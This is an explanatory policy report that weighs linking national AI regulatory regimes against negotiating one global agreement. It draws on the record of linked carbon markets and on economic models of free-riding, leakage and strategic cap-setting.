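# Linking national AI regimes or negotiating one global agreement

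## The two routes to common AI rules

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence separately. The European Union has its AI Act, China has registration and security-assessment rules for generative AI, and California has a statute on the largest models, while the United States federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. But developers train a model in one country and sell it in dozens. Countries that want common rules can either link the regimes they already have, by accepting one another's licences, test results, compute reports or payments, or negotiate one agreement that sets the same obligations for all of them. Governments have tried both for greenhouse gases, and the experience and theory of linked carbon markets in particular can inform the choice for AI.

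### Why national rules leave a gap

Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that purely national and regional rules will fall short, because many AI harms spill across borders and AI supply chains run through many countries. This gives a state good reason to care about its neighbours' rules, but it does not explain why the neighbours would leave those rules weak when some of the harm falls on them too.

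The usual explanation is free-riding. Each state bears the full cost of its own restraint but gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the restraint to others. In an invented example, ten equal states have one AI developer each. Requiring a thorough safety test before release costs a state $3 billion in delay and lost sales, and lowers the expected damage from AI by $1 billion in each of the ten states. A state that acts alone therefore loses $2 billion on balance, so it does not require the test. If all ten require it, each has a net gain of $7 billion. But a state would do better still by staying out while the other nine require the test, because it would gain $9 billion at no cost.

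The same logic holds when restraint comes in degrees. Suppose there are *n* equal states, and each unit of restraint by any state brings every state a benefit *b*. A state that supplies *q* units loses ½*cq*² by doing so. If it counts only its own benefit, it stops where the loss from one more unit, *cq*, equals *b*, so it supplies *b/c*. If the states maximised their joint net benefit, each would supply *nb/c*. Ten equal states acting separately therefore supply a tenth of the restraint that would serve them best.

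The result is less severe in practice because states are not equal. A state that would suffer 40 per cent of the world's damage counts 40 per cent of the benefit when it sets its rules, which is one reason large economies regulate without waiting for others. Leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to a place with weaker rules, has the opposite effect. If half of the testing state's AI development moves abroad and goes untested, the test averts $5 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, and the state's own share falls to $500 million.

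The argument also assumes that governments roughly agree on how large the harm is. A government that thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely sets *b* near zero and sees little to gain from anyone's restraint. An agreement can stop states from free-riding on a benefit they all believe in, but it does much less to resolve a disagreement about whether the benefit exists.

### Links, recognition, harmonization and a global instrument

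A link is an arrangement in which one jurisdiction accepts another's allowances, approvals, reports or payments as meeting its own rules. It can be one-way. Mutual recognition is a two-way link in which each side accepts the other's regulatory decisions or test results. Harmonization makes the rules, or their stringency, the same across jurisdictions. A global instrument is one agreement, negotiated among many states, that sets common obligations for all of them.

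Recognition and harmonization can each exist without the other, though people often confuse them. A visitor may drive in Britain on a French licence, although the two countries set different driving tests and drive on opposite sides of the road. Britain needs only reasonable confidence that French examiners pass competent drivers. Similarly, California and Québec accept each other's carbon allowances under separate laws, as do the EU and Switzerland. Conversely, two countries could write identical rules for AI testing and each still insist on running the test itself, so a developer would have to go through the same test twice.

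AI law already has an example of one-way deference, though within one country rather than between two. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California will accept a company's compliance with comparable federal standards instead of asking for a duplicate filing.

Recognition requires less of governments than harmonization does, since nobody has to rewrite a statute. But once a country accepts foreign approvals, the weaker of the two standards can govern what reaches its market. Partners therefore tend to want a common floor, a minimum that every participant must meet and may exceed, before they recognise each other's approvals. A global instrument can include that floor in its obligations, but the states whose participation matters most must all consent, and the free-rider in the example above does best by withholding consent.

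The two routes can also be combined. Trager and colleagues propose that a few major states agree on shared standards and set up an international body to certify whether whole national regimes meet them. States that fail would face trade restrictions.

### Caps, allowances and levies

Most of the evidence on linking comes from carbon markets, so this report uses some of their terms. An emissions trading system sets a cap on the total tonnes of greenhouse gas that covered firms may emit over a period. The government issues allowances up to that cap, each permitting one tonne of emissions, and firms may buy and sell them. A levy is a charge on each tonne emitted, with no limit on the total. Marginal abatement cost is the cost to a firm of cutting one more tonne.

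Trade is worthwhile because that cost varies. If one factory can cut a tonne for €20 and another only for €80, the first can make the cut and sell its spare allowance to the second at, say, €50. Both gain €30, and total emissions stay at the cap. A link between two trading systems allows this trade across a border. Under a €50 levy, the first factory would also cut and the second would pay, but nobody would know in advance how many factories would cut.

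A cap fixes the quantity but leaves the price uncertain, while a levy does the reverse. When damage climbs steeply past some level, a cap is safer because exceeding that level is the worse mistake. When damage rises slowly but compliance costs climb steeply, a levy is safer because a badly chosen cap could make compliance ruinously expensive. For AI, a limit on training computation would be a cap, and a charge per unit of computation would be a levy.

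### Three kinds of national AI regime

A licensing regime requires a developer to get a government's approval before training, releasing or exporting a model. A levy charges the developer in proportion to something the government can measure, such as the amount of computation the developer uses. Compute reporting requires the developer to tell a regulator about its model or its safety practices once training passes a compute threshold. Regulators count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

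Laws based on compute thresholds are the most developed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts publication and incident-reporting duties on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, as Brookings notes. A model between those two figures exceeds only the EU threshold. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a similar statute in July 2026, with disclosure duties from January 2027. These laws use computation mainly to determine which models they cover. The公 public or the regulator then receives information largely about risks and incidents, and much less about the computation itself.

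Licensing is rarer, and China comes closest to it among the large jurisdictions. Brookings describes Chinese requirements for algorithm registration, content moderation, and security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. These rules are meant more for state control over AI and its content than for preventing catastrophic accidents, so a foreign safety regulator could not simply treat a Chinese approval as a safety test.

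The United States has pursued both voluntary and mandatory controls on advanced AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release to trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its letter told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to them, and the company responded by withdrawing both models from all users.

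The legal basis for that letter was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export regulations cover the "release" of technology, but a user who prompts a model never sees its weights (the numbers that make it up) or its code. The government rescinded the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The United States therefore had something like an export licence for frontier AI for 18 days, but it still has no general licensing law.

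Levies are the least advanced, and none of the measures above contains one. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but these are not levies, which are charged on lawful activity. In comparing the two routes, AI levies are best treated as a proposal.

### The White House Accord and the state of federal law

The main federal development of autumn 2026 was a set of promises. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, for which the White House's later list has SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers. Companies should:

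- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- have an internal team check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- give an independent committee of the board oversight of all of this.

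The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text leaves room for laws or regulations later. Trump called it "morally binding". Even within the signatories' circle, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In early December the companies added dates, agreeing to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

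Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Mills surveyed the field on 20 September, and the proposals before it vary considerably. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and catastrophic-risk assessment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release. If one of these passes, the United States would have mandatory audits or pre-release approvals that other countries could recognise.

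The US federal government currently has little to offer a partner. A link needs an official act on each side, such as a licence, a test result or a filed report. A European regulator could choose to accept the findings of an auditor that OpenAI hires under the Accord, but Washington would have no federal requirement to waive in return. The voluntary review under the June order is no easier to link, because the NSA uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models fall under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that the voluntary design leaves gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. State laws are easier to link, though a future federal statute could displace them.

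### What "more reliably" means

Five factors determine whether linking national regimes or negotiating a global agreement is the more reliable way to reach common rules, and either route can do well on some and badly on others.

- Chance of agreement: how likely the governments concerned are to conclude the arrangement at all.
- Stringency: how much the rule changes what developers do. A rule that writes down existing practice scores low, however many states sign it.
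- Coverage: the share of the dangerous activity that falls under the rule. For frontier AI, a count of countries is a poor measure of this, because a handful of companies do most of the work.
- Speed: the time from the start of talks to the day the duties bind.
- Durability: whether the rule survives a change of government, a trade dispute or a partner's wish to leave.

The Accord does much better on some of these criteria than on others. The companies went from signature to dated commitments in about ten weeks, which is very fast. Its stringency is hard to judge because the minimum standards due in January are internal. It covers only six companies in one country. American precedent for durability is discouraging. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it.

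The tests can be combined roughly by multiplying them. Suppose a network of links has an 80 per cent chance of being set up and would cover 40 per cent of frontier development, while a global instrument has a 20 per cent chance and would cover 90 per cent. If the two are equally strict, fast and durable, the links have an expected coverage of 32 per cent and the instrument 18 per cent. These numbers are again invented, and the multiplication assumes that each extra percentage point of coverage is worth as much as the last. That is roughly right for carbon, since a tonne does the same damage wherever a firm emits it. But if a single AI developer outside the rules could cause a catastrophe, 40 per cent coverage may reduce the risk very little, and a small chance of near-complete coverage could be worth more.

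## How carbon-market links work and how they have fared

Governments have linked separately legislated carbon markets only a handful of times. California and Québec have linked theirs since 2014, and the EU and Switzerland since 2020. Ontario left a link within months of joining, and Australia abandoned a planned link before it started.

### How a link produces a single price

Two governments that want to link their carbon markets first need compatible rules. Both must measure emissions reliably, since an allowance from a country that undercounts its emissions represents less than a tonne of real emission cuts. They must also agree on price controls, because after linking, one country's controls affect the other's market. Suppose country B promises to sell unlimited allowances at €50. Once B's allowances count in country A, no firm in A will pay more than €50 either, so B's price ceiling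 applies in both countries. If A instead sets a price floor by refusing to auction allowances below €30 while B's cost €20, firms in A will buy from B and the allowances A auctions will go unsold.

Each government must then change its own law to let firms surrender the other's allowances, which means handing them to the regulator to cover emissions. These changes are the main legal step in creating the link, and the two governments usually make them through separate acts on separate timetables.

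The governments also have to connect their registries, the electronic ledgers that record who holds each allowance. California and Québec share one registry, while the EU and Switzerland keep separate ones and transfer allowances between them. Either arrangement has to prevent a firm from using the same allowance twice.

Firms in the market with the higher price then buy allowances from the other market until the two prices meet. Some partners speed this up by selling their allowances together. California, Québec and Washington state plan to hold joint auctions with a common price, according to *Washington, California and Québec sign carbon market agreement*, from the Washington State Governor's Office.

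### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B must each cut emissions by 30 units. After *a* units of cuts, the next unit costs 2*a* in A and *a* in B. Without a link, each country's allowance price is the cost of its last unit, which is 60 in A and 30 in B. Adding up the cost of every unit gives *a*² in A and *a*²/2 in B, so A spends 900 and B spends 450, for a total of 1,350.

With a link, firms in both countries face the same price *P*. Firms in A cut until 2*a* = *P* and firms in B until *a* = *P*, so together they cut *P*/2 + *P* units. The two caps still require 60 units of cuts in total, so *P* is 40.

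| | A alone | B alone | A linked | B linked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowance price | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Units cut | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Cost of the cuts | 900 | 450 | 400 | 800 |
| Paid (+) or received (−) for 10 allowances | 0 | 0 | +400 | −400 |
| Net cost | 900 | 450 | 800 | 400 |

The total cost falls to 1,200. A saves 100 and B saves 50, while total emissions stay the same.

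Both countries gain, but some people in each lose. A factory in B that has to buy allowances now pays 40 for each instead of 30. In A, anyone holding spare allowances sees their value fall by a third. A also sends 400 abroad every year and cuts its own emissions less, which may be hard to defend to voters who were promised cleaner local air.

Countries can gain from a link even if their average prices are identical. Suppose two countries each normally have to cut 40 units, and that after *a* units have been cut, the next one costs *a*. Both then have a price of 40. In one year, a harsh winter forces the first to cut 50 units to stay under its cap, while a mild one lets the second cut only 30. Separately they spend 1,250 and 450, or 1,700 in total. With a link, each cuts 40 and they spend 1,600 in total, a saving of 100. The link would have saved nothing if the same weather had hit both.

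### How large the gains could be

Doda, Quemin and Taschini (2019), in *Linking permit markets multilaterally*, put both kinds of gain into one formula. Let *γ* be the number of extra units that a country's firms cut when the price rises by one. Let *p* be the country's price on its own and *P* the linked price. The country's gain from the link is then

½ *γ* (*p* − *P*)².

In the first example *γ* is ½ for A and 1 for B, which gives the gains of 100 and 50. When prices vary unpredictably, the expected gain is

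½ *γ* [ (average *p* − average *P*)² + variance of (*p* − *P*) ].

Doda and colleagues call the part from the first term effort sharing, because it comes from lasting differences in how much it costs each country to meet its cap. They call the part from the second term risk sharing, because it comes from shocks that affect the countries differently.

They applied the model to the electricity sectors of Australia, Canada, the EU, South Korea and the United States in 2030, assuming each meets its Paris Agreement pledge. Without links, expected allowance prices ranged from about $27 a tonne in Australia to $114 in Canada. Linking all five would save up to $3.26 billion a year in 2005 dollars, with $1.58 billion from effort sharing and $1.68 billion from risk sharing. Australia accounts for $1.38 billion of the effort-sharing gain because its allowances would sell for about $86 in the linked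 market.

These are modest savings. The paper's cost curves and price data imply that the five would spend roughly $35 billion a year meeting their caps separately, so a full link would save them about a tenth. That is probably too high. Doda and colleagues call the figures "illustrative upper bounds", and their model leaves out the costs of negotiating and running a link. It also assumes at first that firms cannot save allowances for later years or borrow from future ones. When the model allows unlimited saving and borrowing, effort-sharing gains fall by about 30 per cent and risk-sharing gains by about 60 per cent, leaving combined gains of about $1.8 billion a year. Risk-sharing gains fall more because firms can get through a bad year by using saved or borrowed allowances instead of trading across borders.

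The model also gives a reason why large links are hard to assemble. The five-way link has the largest total gain, but none of its members would choose it first. The United States would gain most from linking with only Australia and the EU, because Australia has cheap allowances to sell and European demand for allowances moves almost independently of American demand. Canadian and Korean demand tends to rise and fall with American demand, so adding either country to a link between the United States and Australia would reduce the American gain. Australia, however, would prefer to add one of them. The paper proves that when preferences diverge in this way, no group can be the first choice of all its members. Side payments could solve this problem, but they are politically difficult.

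The partners also lose little by stopping short of a full link, provided they are grouped well. If the United States linked with Australia while Canada, the EU and South Korea formed a second group, the five would still get 86 per cent of the gain from a full link. If Australia and the EU formed one group and the other three formed the second, they would lose almost 40 per cent of it. Cost savings are therefore a much stronger reason for governments to find a few well-matched partners than to bring everyone into one market.

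The largest effort-sharing gains can also be the hardest to obtain. A wide gap between two systems' carbon prices means large savings from linking, but Doda and colleagues point out that it also means large, lasting payments abroad and may be a sign that the two governments want different things from carbon pricing.

### California, Québec and Ontario

California and Québec both began enforcing their caps in 2013 and linked their markets on 1 January 2014. They held their first joint auction that November. The link has lasted nearly thirteen years, despite a federal legal challenge. In October 2019 the Trump administration sued California, arguing that the agreement with Québec intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. A federal district court rejected the case in two rulings in 2020, and the Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021.

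Ontario put the link to a harder test when it joined California and Québec on 1 January 2018, a year after opening its own market. Its cap for 2018 was about 136 million tonnes, more than twice Québec's. The three held joint auctions in February and May. In June, Ontario elected the Progressive Conservatives under Doug Ford, who had promised to scrap the scheme. On 15 June, two weeks before taking office, Ford confirmed that Ontario would leave, and California and Québec blocked transfers from Ontario accounts the same day. On 3 July the new government revoked the trading regulation and banned firms in Ontario from trading allowances. The linking agreement had committed each member only to "endeavour" to give twelve months' notice, so California and Québec had no practical way to make Ontario leave more slowly.

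Ontario's exit left firms in California and Québec holding Ontario allowances that were no longer backed by a cap. Cancelling these allowances would have hurt firms that had bought them in good faith, but accepting them without adjustment would have let firms there emit more than the two caps permitted. California and Québec accepted them and retired some of their own allowances to compensate. About 13.2 million more allowances had flowed out of Ontario than into it, so California retired about 11.34 million and Québec about 1.85 million.

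Firms with allowances in Ontario accounts did worse. They could not move the allowances out of the province, and the government set aside only about C$5 million for compensation, though auctions had raised nearly C$3 billion. The American trading firm Koch, which had bought about $30 million worth of allowances in the May auction, brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. An arbitration tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 for lack of jurisdiction.

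Ontario's exit barely affected the market. California and Québec held the next auction on 14 August without Ontario and sold every current allowance on offer at $15.05, up from $14.65 in May. This is good evidence that a link can keep working after losing a large member, though the conditions made that easier. Ontario had taken part for less than six months, and the price could not have fallen far because the auction had a minimum price of $14.53.

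New Jersey's exit from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a joint carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, was more orderly. Governor Chris Christie announced in May 2011 that the state would leave, but it stayed until the end of that year, when the market's first three-year compliance period ended. The other states kept the market running, and New Jersey returned in 2020 under a different governor.

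### Washington's unfinished entry

Washington passed its carbon-market law in 2021 and opened the market in 2023, intending from the start to link it with others. In November 2024 about 62 per cent of the state's voters rejected a proposal to repeal the law, which removed the most immediate threat to a link. Washington signed the linking agreement with California and Québec on 25 June 2026.

The signature did not connect the markets. Under Washington's law it gave the state authority to accept its partners' allowances, but California had several steps left. The state's climate regulator had to send an analysis to the governor, who then had to make formal findings with advice from the attorney general. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec sign agreement with Washington*, the governor must find that:

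- the partner's programme is at least as strict as California's;
- California can still enforce its own climate laws as fully as the law permits;
- the link provides for enforcement by California or the partner;
- the link does not expose California to significant liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 23 September that he had made these findings. Washington announced the same day that it had finished changing its own regulations, including its auction rules (Washington State Governor's Office, *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California's regulator still had to adopt a regulation accepting Washington's allowances, after a public process, and Québec still had to update its own rules. Officials expect the link to start in 2027. If it does, the process will have taken about four years from the opening of Washington's market,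 even though Washington designed that market for linking.

### The EU's links with Switzerland and Australia

The EU's link with Switzerland took much longer. In December 2010, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate, and talks began in 2011. They slowed after Swiss voters backed limits on immigration from the EU in February 2014, a dispute unrelated to carbon. Officials initialled a text in January 2016, and the two sides signed it in November 2017. The agreement took effect on 1 January 2020, but the registries could not exchange allowances until that September.

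Linking the Swiss and EU carbon markets took almost ten years, though the Swiss market was very small. The Swiss cap was about 5 million tonnes a year, while the EU's was about 1.8 billion, some 350 times as large. Swiss firms got access to a far deeper market, and in return Switzerland in effect adopted the EU's carbon price, because its own supply and demand are too small to move that price noticeably.

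The EU and Australia agreed much more quickly. In August 2012 they announced that Australian firms could use EU allowances from July 2015, and that the link would run both ways by July 2018. Australia was then charging large emitters a fixed A$23 a tonne, with trading due to follow. But Tony Abbott's Liberal–National coalition won the election of September 2013 after campaigning against the "carbon tax", and Parliament repealed the scheme in July 2014, ending the link a year before its first stage was due.

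In both Australia and Ontario, the new government mainly wanted to end carbon pricing at home, and the link disappeared along with the domestic law that supported it. A treaty with strict exit rules might have slowed this down or made it more expensive, but a link is hard to maintain once one side no longer has a carbon market.

### Where the EU–UK link stands

The EU and the United Kingdom announced on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed to link their carbon markets, but the link does not exist yet. They published a draft text on 26 November, which lawyers and translators still have to check before the two sides can sign it, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026). The agreement cannot enter into force until both sides have ratified it and two unrelated agreements, one on food and agricultural standards and one on a youth exchange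 scheme. They could agree to apply the carbon agreement provisionally before then.

The target date for linking the UK and EU emissions trading systems is 1 January 2028. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026) explains that firms could use the link from the start to cover their 2027 emissions.

British firms took part in the EU carbon market from its launch in 2005 until the end of 2020, and the UK's 2021 replacement closely resembled it. The post-Brexit trade agreement committed both sides to give linking "serious consideration", and 40 industry bodies called in April 2021 for the process to start. But the two governments did not commit to negotiating a link until May 2025, after a Labour government had set out to improve relations with the EU. If the link opens on time, firms will have spent seven years in separate markets with very similar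 rules. The similar rules made the link easier to design, but it also depended on both governments wanting one.

Traders seem to have started closing the price gap already. UK allowances cost 21.8 per cent less than EU ones on average in the first half of 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026). Reuters' *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026) puts the prices on the day of the announcement at about £60 ($79) and €82 ($90), a gap of about 12 per cent. The narrowing may partly have other causes, but a UK allowance is worth more to a buyer who expects to use it in the EU. The EU market is more than ten times as large, so most of the remaining adjustment will probably be in the UK price.

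Besides the savings from trade, the British government expects the agreement to add as much as £3.8 billion a year to the economy by 2040, and hopes it will exempt British exports from the EU's carbon border charge.

The UK accepts a good deal of EU authority in return. It commits to "dynamic alignment", which means updating its rules whenever the EU changes rules the agreement covers. British officials can contribute while the EU drafts those changes, but the UK gets no vote. If the UK refuses a change, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures". Independent arbitrators would settle disputes, with the EU's Court of Justice interpreting any questions of EU law. If one side ignored a ruling, the other could suspend parts of the wider trade agreement.

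That last power gives the link some protection that Ontario's partners lacked, since a government in breach could lose more than access to the carbon market. Either side may still terminate the link by giving notice, and it also ends if the main trade agreement does, unless the two sides decide otherwise. The food-standards agreement has a stronger deterrent, because a party that terminates it in the first ten years must normally pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks.

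A change of government could undo the link, as happened in Ontario and Australia. Reuters reported that Kemi Badenoch, leader of the opposition Conservatives, wants to abolish Britain's carbon levies. The next general election is due by August 2029, less than two years after the link's target date.

### How much harmonization came first

Partners did most of the harmonizing before they linked. California and Québec both worked from a design that the Western Climate Initiative, a group of American states and Canadian provinces, published in 2008 and developed further in 2010. Both governments adopted their regulations in late 2011, then spent about two years aligning them. By the time they linked, they had the same three-year compliance periods, the same limit on offset credits (credits for emissions cuts made outside the capped sectors) and minimum auction prices that rose by the same formula.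 Ontario later built its market from the same design.

Switzerland made almost all the changes needed to link its scheme with the EU's. The Swiss scheme had been voluntary until 2013, when the government made it compulsory for large industrial plants and redesigned it along EU lines. The government then added aviation and fossil-fuel power stations, as the link required. Australia agreed to give up a planned minimum price of A$15 and to limit its firms' use of cheap international credits to 12.5 per cent of their obligations. The British government will likewise drop its minimum auction price when its link opens.

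Harmonization continued after the links opened, but more slowly and mostly through one partner adapting to the other. Switzerland followed the EU in raising the annual reduction in its cap to 2.2 per cent from 2021. The UK has promised dynamic alignment, which makes following EU rule changes a legal duty. California and Québec are formally more equal because neither must copy the other, but each must consult the other before changing its rules, since any change affects the shared price.

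These governments still had to agree on many detailed rules before linking, and the link then gave both sides a reason to keep those rules aligned. The prospect of a link probably helped them reach agreement. Washington changed its auction rules to join a larger market, and Switzerland had little other reason to copy the EU so closely. But all of these governments had already decided to put a price on carbon, so their experience provides much less evidence about whether a link could persuade a reluctant government to regulate in the first place.

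The partners allowed more differences in the caps themselves. These links set something close to a common minimum standard, but none requires both sides to make equally deep cuts. California may link only with a programme at least as strict as its own, Switzerland had to match the EU's rate of reduction, and the terms for the EU–UK talks required a British cap at least as ambitious as the EU's. Above that minimum, each government still decides how many allowances to issue, and a government that expects its firms to sell allowances abroad has some reason to issue more.

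## Whether links grow into a global coalition

The savings that Doda and colleagues calculated depend on each country keeping the cap it pledged, but governments that set their own caps may change them once their firms can trade abroad. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) models how self-interested governments would respond. Those that care less about emissions issue more allowances than they would without trade, because they can sell the extra ones. Those that care more usually issue fewer, because they can buy cheap cuts abroad. Total emissions may rise or fall. Requiring every country's consent does not solve the problem, since countries may reject a link that would reduce pollution or unanimously approve one that would increase it.

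### How trade changes a government's cap

A country that issues an extra allowance gains the market price *p* but suffers climate damage *b* from the extra emissions. The allowance also lowers the market price slightly, which hurts countries that sell allowances and helps those that buy them. Each government stops issuing allowances when these effects balance. Sales equal purchases across the whole market, so the gains and losses from the lower price cancel out, and *p* settles at the average of the countries' *b*. D'Amato and Valentini (2011) derive this from Helm's model in *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*. The best price for the countries jointly is the sum of their *b*, so if ten countries link their markets but set their caps separately, the price is a tenth of that.

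*International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (Godal and Holtsmark, 2010) gives an example with two countries. Each unit of emissions cuts is worth 1 to the less concerned country and 3 to the more concerned one. After *a* units of cuts, the next costs *a* in the less concerned country and 3*a* in the more concerned one. Without a link, each country cuts one unit. With a link, the price is 2, so the less concerned country cuts two units and the more concerned country cuts two-thirds of a unit. Total cuts rise from 2 to 2⅔ units.

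If the two countries swap cost curves, the link reduces total cuts instead.

| | Concerned country has the steeper costs | Concerned country has the flatter costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units cut without a link | 2 | 3⅓ |
| Units cut with a link | 2⅔ | 2⅔ |
| Units cut at the joint optimum | 5⅓ | 5⅓ |
| Concerned country's gain from the link | +0.17 | −2.17 |
| Less concerned country's gain from the link | +1.83 | +1.50 |

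In the right-hand column, the less concerned country issues more allowances than its firms would need even if it had no climate policy. Economists call the surplus "hot air", because buyers pay for cuts that nobody makes.

### Why the models disagree

Two papers from Statistics Norway reach pessimistic conclusions about linking. In Holtsmark and Sommervoll (2008), *International emissions trading in a non-cooperative equilibrium*, the right-hand column is the normal case. A small country gets only a small share of the benefit from a stable climate, so its *b* is low. It also has fewer cheap ways to cut emissions, so its costs rise faster. When small and large countries link, the small ones therefore add more allowances than the large ones withdraw, and the large ones tend to lose. In Holtsmark and Sommervoll's two-country model, the more concerned country always loses when emissions rise,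 which rules out Helm's suggestion that every country might still gain from a link that raised emissions.

Carbone, Helm and Rutherford (2008), in *The Case for International Emission Trade*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They modelled the world economy in 2015 as six regions. Some regions consider a proposed link, each decides whether to join, and each then sets its cap in its own interest. Without emission trade, global emissions fall 7.8 per cent below business as usual. With full cooperation, they fall 21.4 per cent. A link between Europe, China and the former Soviet Union closes about half of that gap, cutting emissions by 14.0 per cent.

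In that link, Europe issues allowances for 28 per cent of its business-as-usual emissions and buys most of the others it needs. China issues allowances for 77 per cent of its business-as-usual emissions and emits 49 per cent. The former Soviet Union issues 121 per cent, so part of what it sells is "hot air", or allowances for emissions that would not have occurred anyway.

The results differ mainly because the modellers made different assumptions about which countries care most. Carbone and colleagues inferred each region's concern from its position in climate negotiations. They assumed that avoiding a tonne of carbon was worth $300 to Europe, $150 to the United States and Japan, $50 to the former Soviet Union and nothing to China. Cuts are therefore expensive in the most concerned region and cheap in the least concerned, as in the left-hand column of the table. When they raised the Chinese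 value to $50 and the Soviet one to $100, the link added 1.9 percentage points to the cuts instead of 6.2. They acknowledge that some studies put China's damage from climate change among the highest, in which case their model would produce little trade.

The result also depends on there being few sellers. China sells so many allowances that it would lose heavily by flooding the market, so it issues fewer than it could. Extra sellers weaken that restraint. Some links would also have to exclude countries that want to join. A link between the United States and China would cut emissions by 11.2 per cent. The former Soviet Union would want to join it, but the United States would then leave. The link between Europe, China and the former Soviet Union could stay open to all, because neither the United States nor Japan would gain by joining. Linking all five regions that set caps strategically would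 cut emissions by 13.6 per cent, slightly less than the three-region link, and at least one of the five would do better outside. The members of a good small link may therefore have reason to keep it small if they set their caps separately.

Godal and Holtsmark object that governments can also tax or subsidise emissions at home. In their example, the seller subsidises its own emissions, which keeps allowances scarce and the price high, while the buyer taxes its emissions so that it needs fewer allowances. Each country ends up cutting one unit, as it did without a link, but the buyer now pays the seller 1¼ and gains nothing in return, so it would choose not to link. Real governments seldom set taxes so precisely, so linking would probably achieve a little more than it does in this example. But they do tax fuel and subsidise industry, and a link that covers only allowances leaves them free to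 undo some of its effect.

A minimum commitment can prevent the worst over-issuing. *How to Boost Countries' Climate Ambitions* (Böhringer, Helm and Schürer, 2023) models governments that choose their own contributions but cannot go below their Paris pledges. According to a policy brief of the same title (Salib, 2024), the pledges alone would cut emissions by 10.3 per cent. Trading would raise this to 17.3 per cent if every country spent its savings on further cuts, and to 22.3 per cent if each followed its own interest above the minimum. The jointly optimal cut is 69 per cent. Governments could also remove the incentive to over-issue by bargaining over one common price instead of separate caps.

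The minimum works in this model partly because governments made their pledges without expecting to trade. A government that expects to sell its surplus has a reason to promise less in the next round. Salib also doubts that many governments could persuade voters to pay for large cuts abroad.

The same team's later work weakens the case for expanding a link. In *Bridging the Ambition Gap in Climate Policy*, Böhringer, Helm and Schürer (2025) found that a two-member club of China and either Europe or South Korea would raise global emissions cuts from 17 to 30 per cent. That is 80 per cent of what a global trading system could achieve.

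### Linking as a process with many steps

In these models, countries respond to a single proposal and the process ends. Real governments can link now, add partners later and renegotiate. *Bottom-Up Strategic Linking of Carbon Markets* (Heitzig, 2012) describes how such a process might run. Countries set up their own markets and link some of them. Partners then agree on how many allowances each will issue, and eventually most of the world shares one market. *Bottom-up linking of carbon markets under far-sighted cap coordination and reversibility* (Heitzig and Kornek, 2018) tests whether self-interested countries would reach that outcome.

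In the model, a state specifies which markets are linked and which members have coordinated their caps. Six countries can be in 41,106 states. A transition from one state to another occurs when countries link, coordinate caps, merge two coalitions or end an agreement. Countries that coordinate choose the total cap that is best for them jointly. They then divide the allowances so that each gets what it had before plus a share of the surplus in proportion to its bargaining power.

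Each state *x* gives a country an immediate payoff *π*(*x*). A country that looks ahead also cares about where the state is likely to lead, so it values *x* at

*V*(*x*) = (1 − *δ*) *π*(*x*) + *δ* Σ *p*(*x*→*y*) *V*(*y*).

Here *p*(*x*→*y*) is the probability that the next state is *y*, and the sum runs over all possible next states, including *x* if nothing changes. The number *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures farsightedness. It is high when governments are patient, steps follow one another quickly and everyone trusts the process to continue. At *δ* = 0, a country considers only its current payoff.

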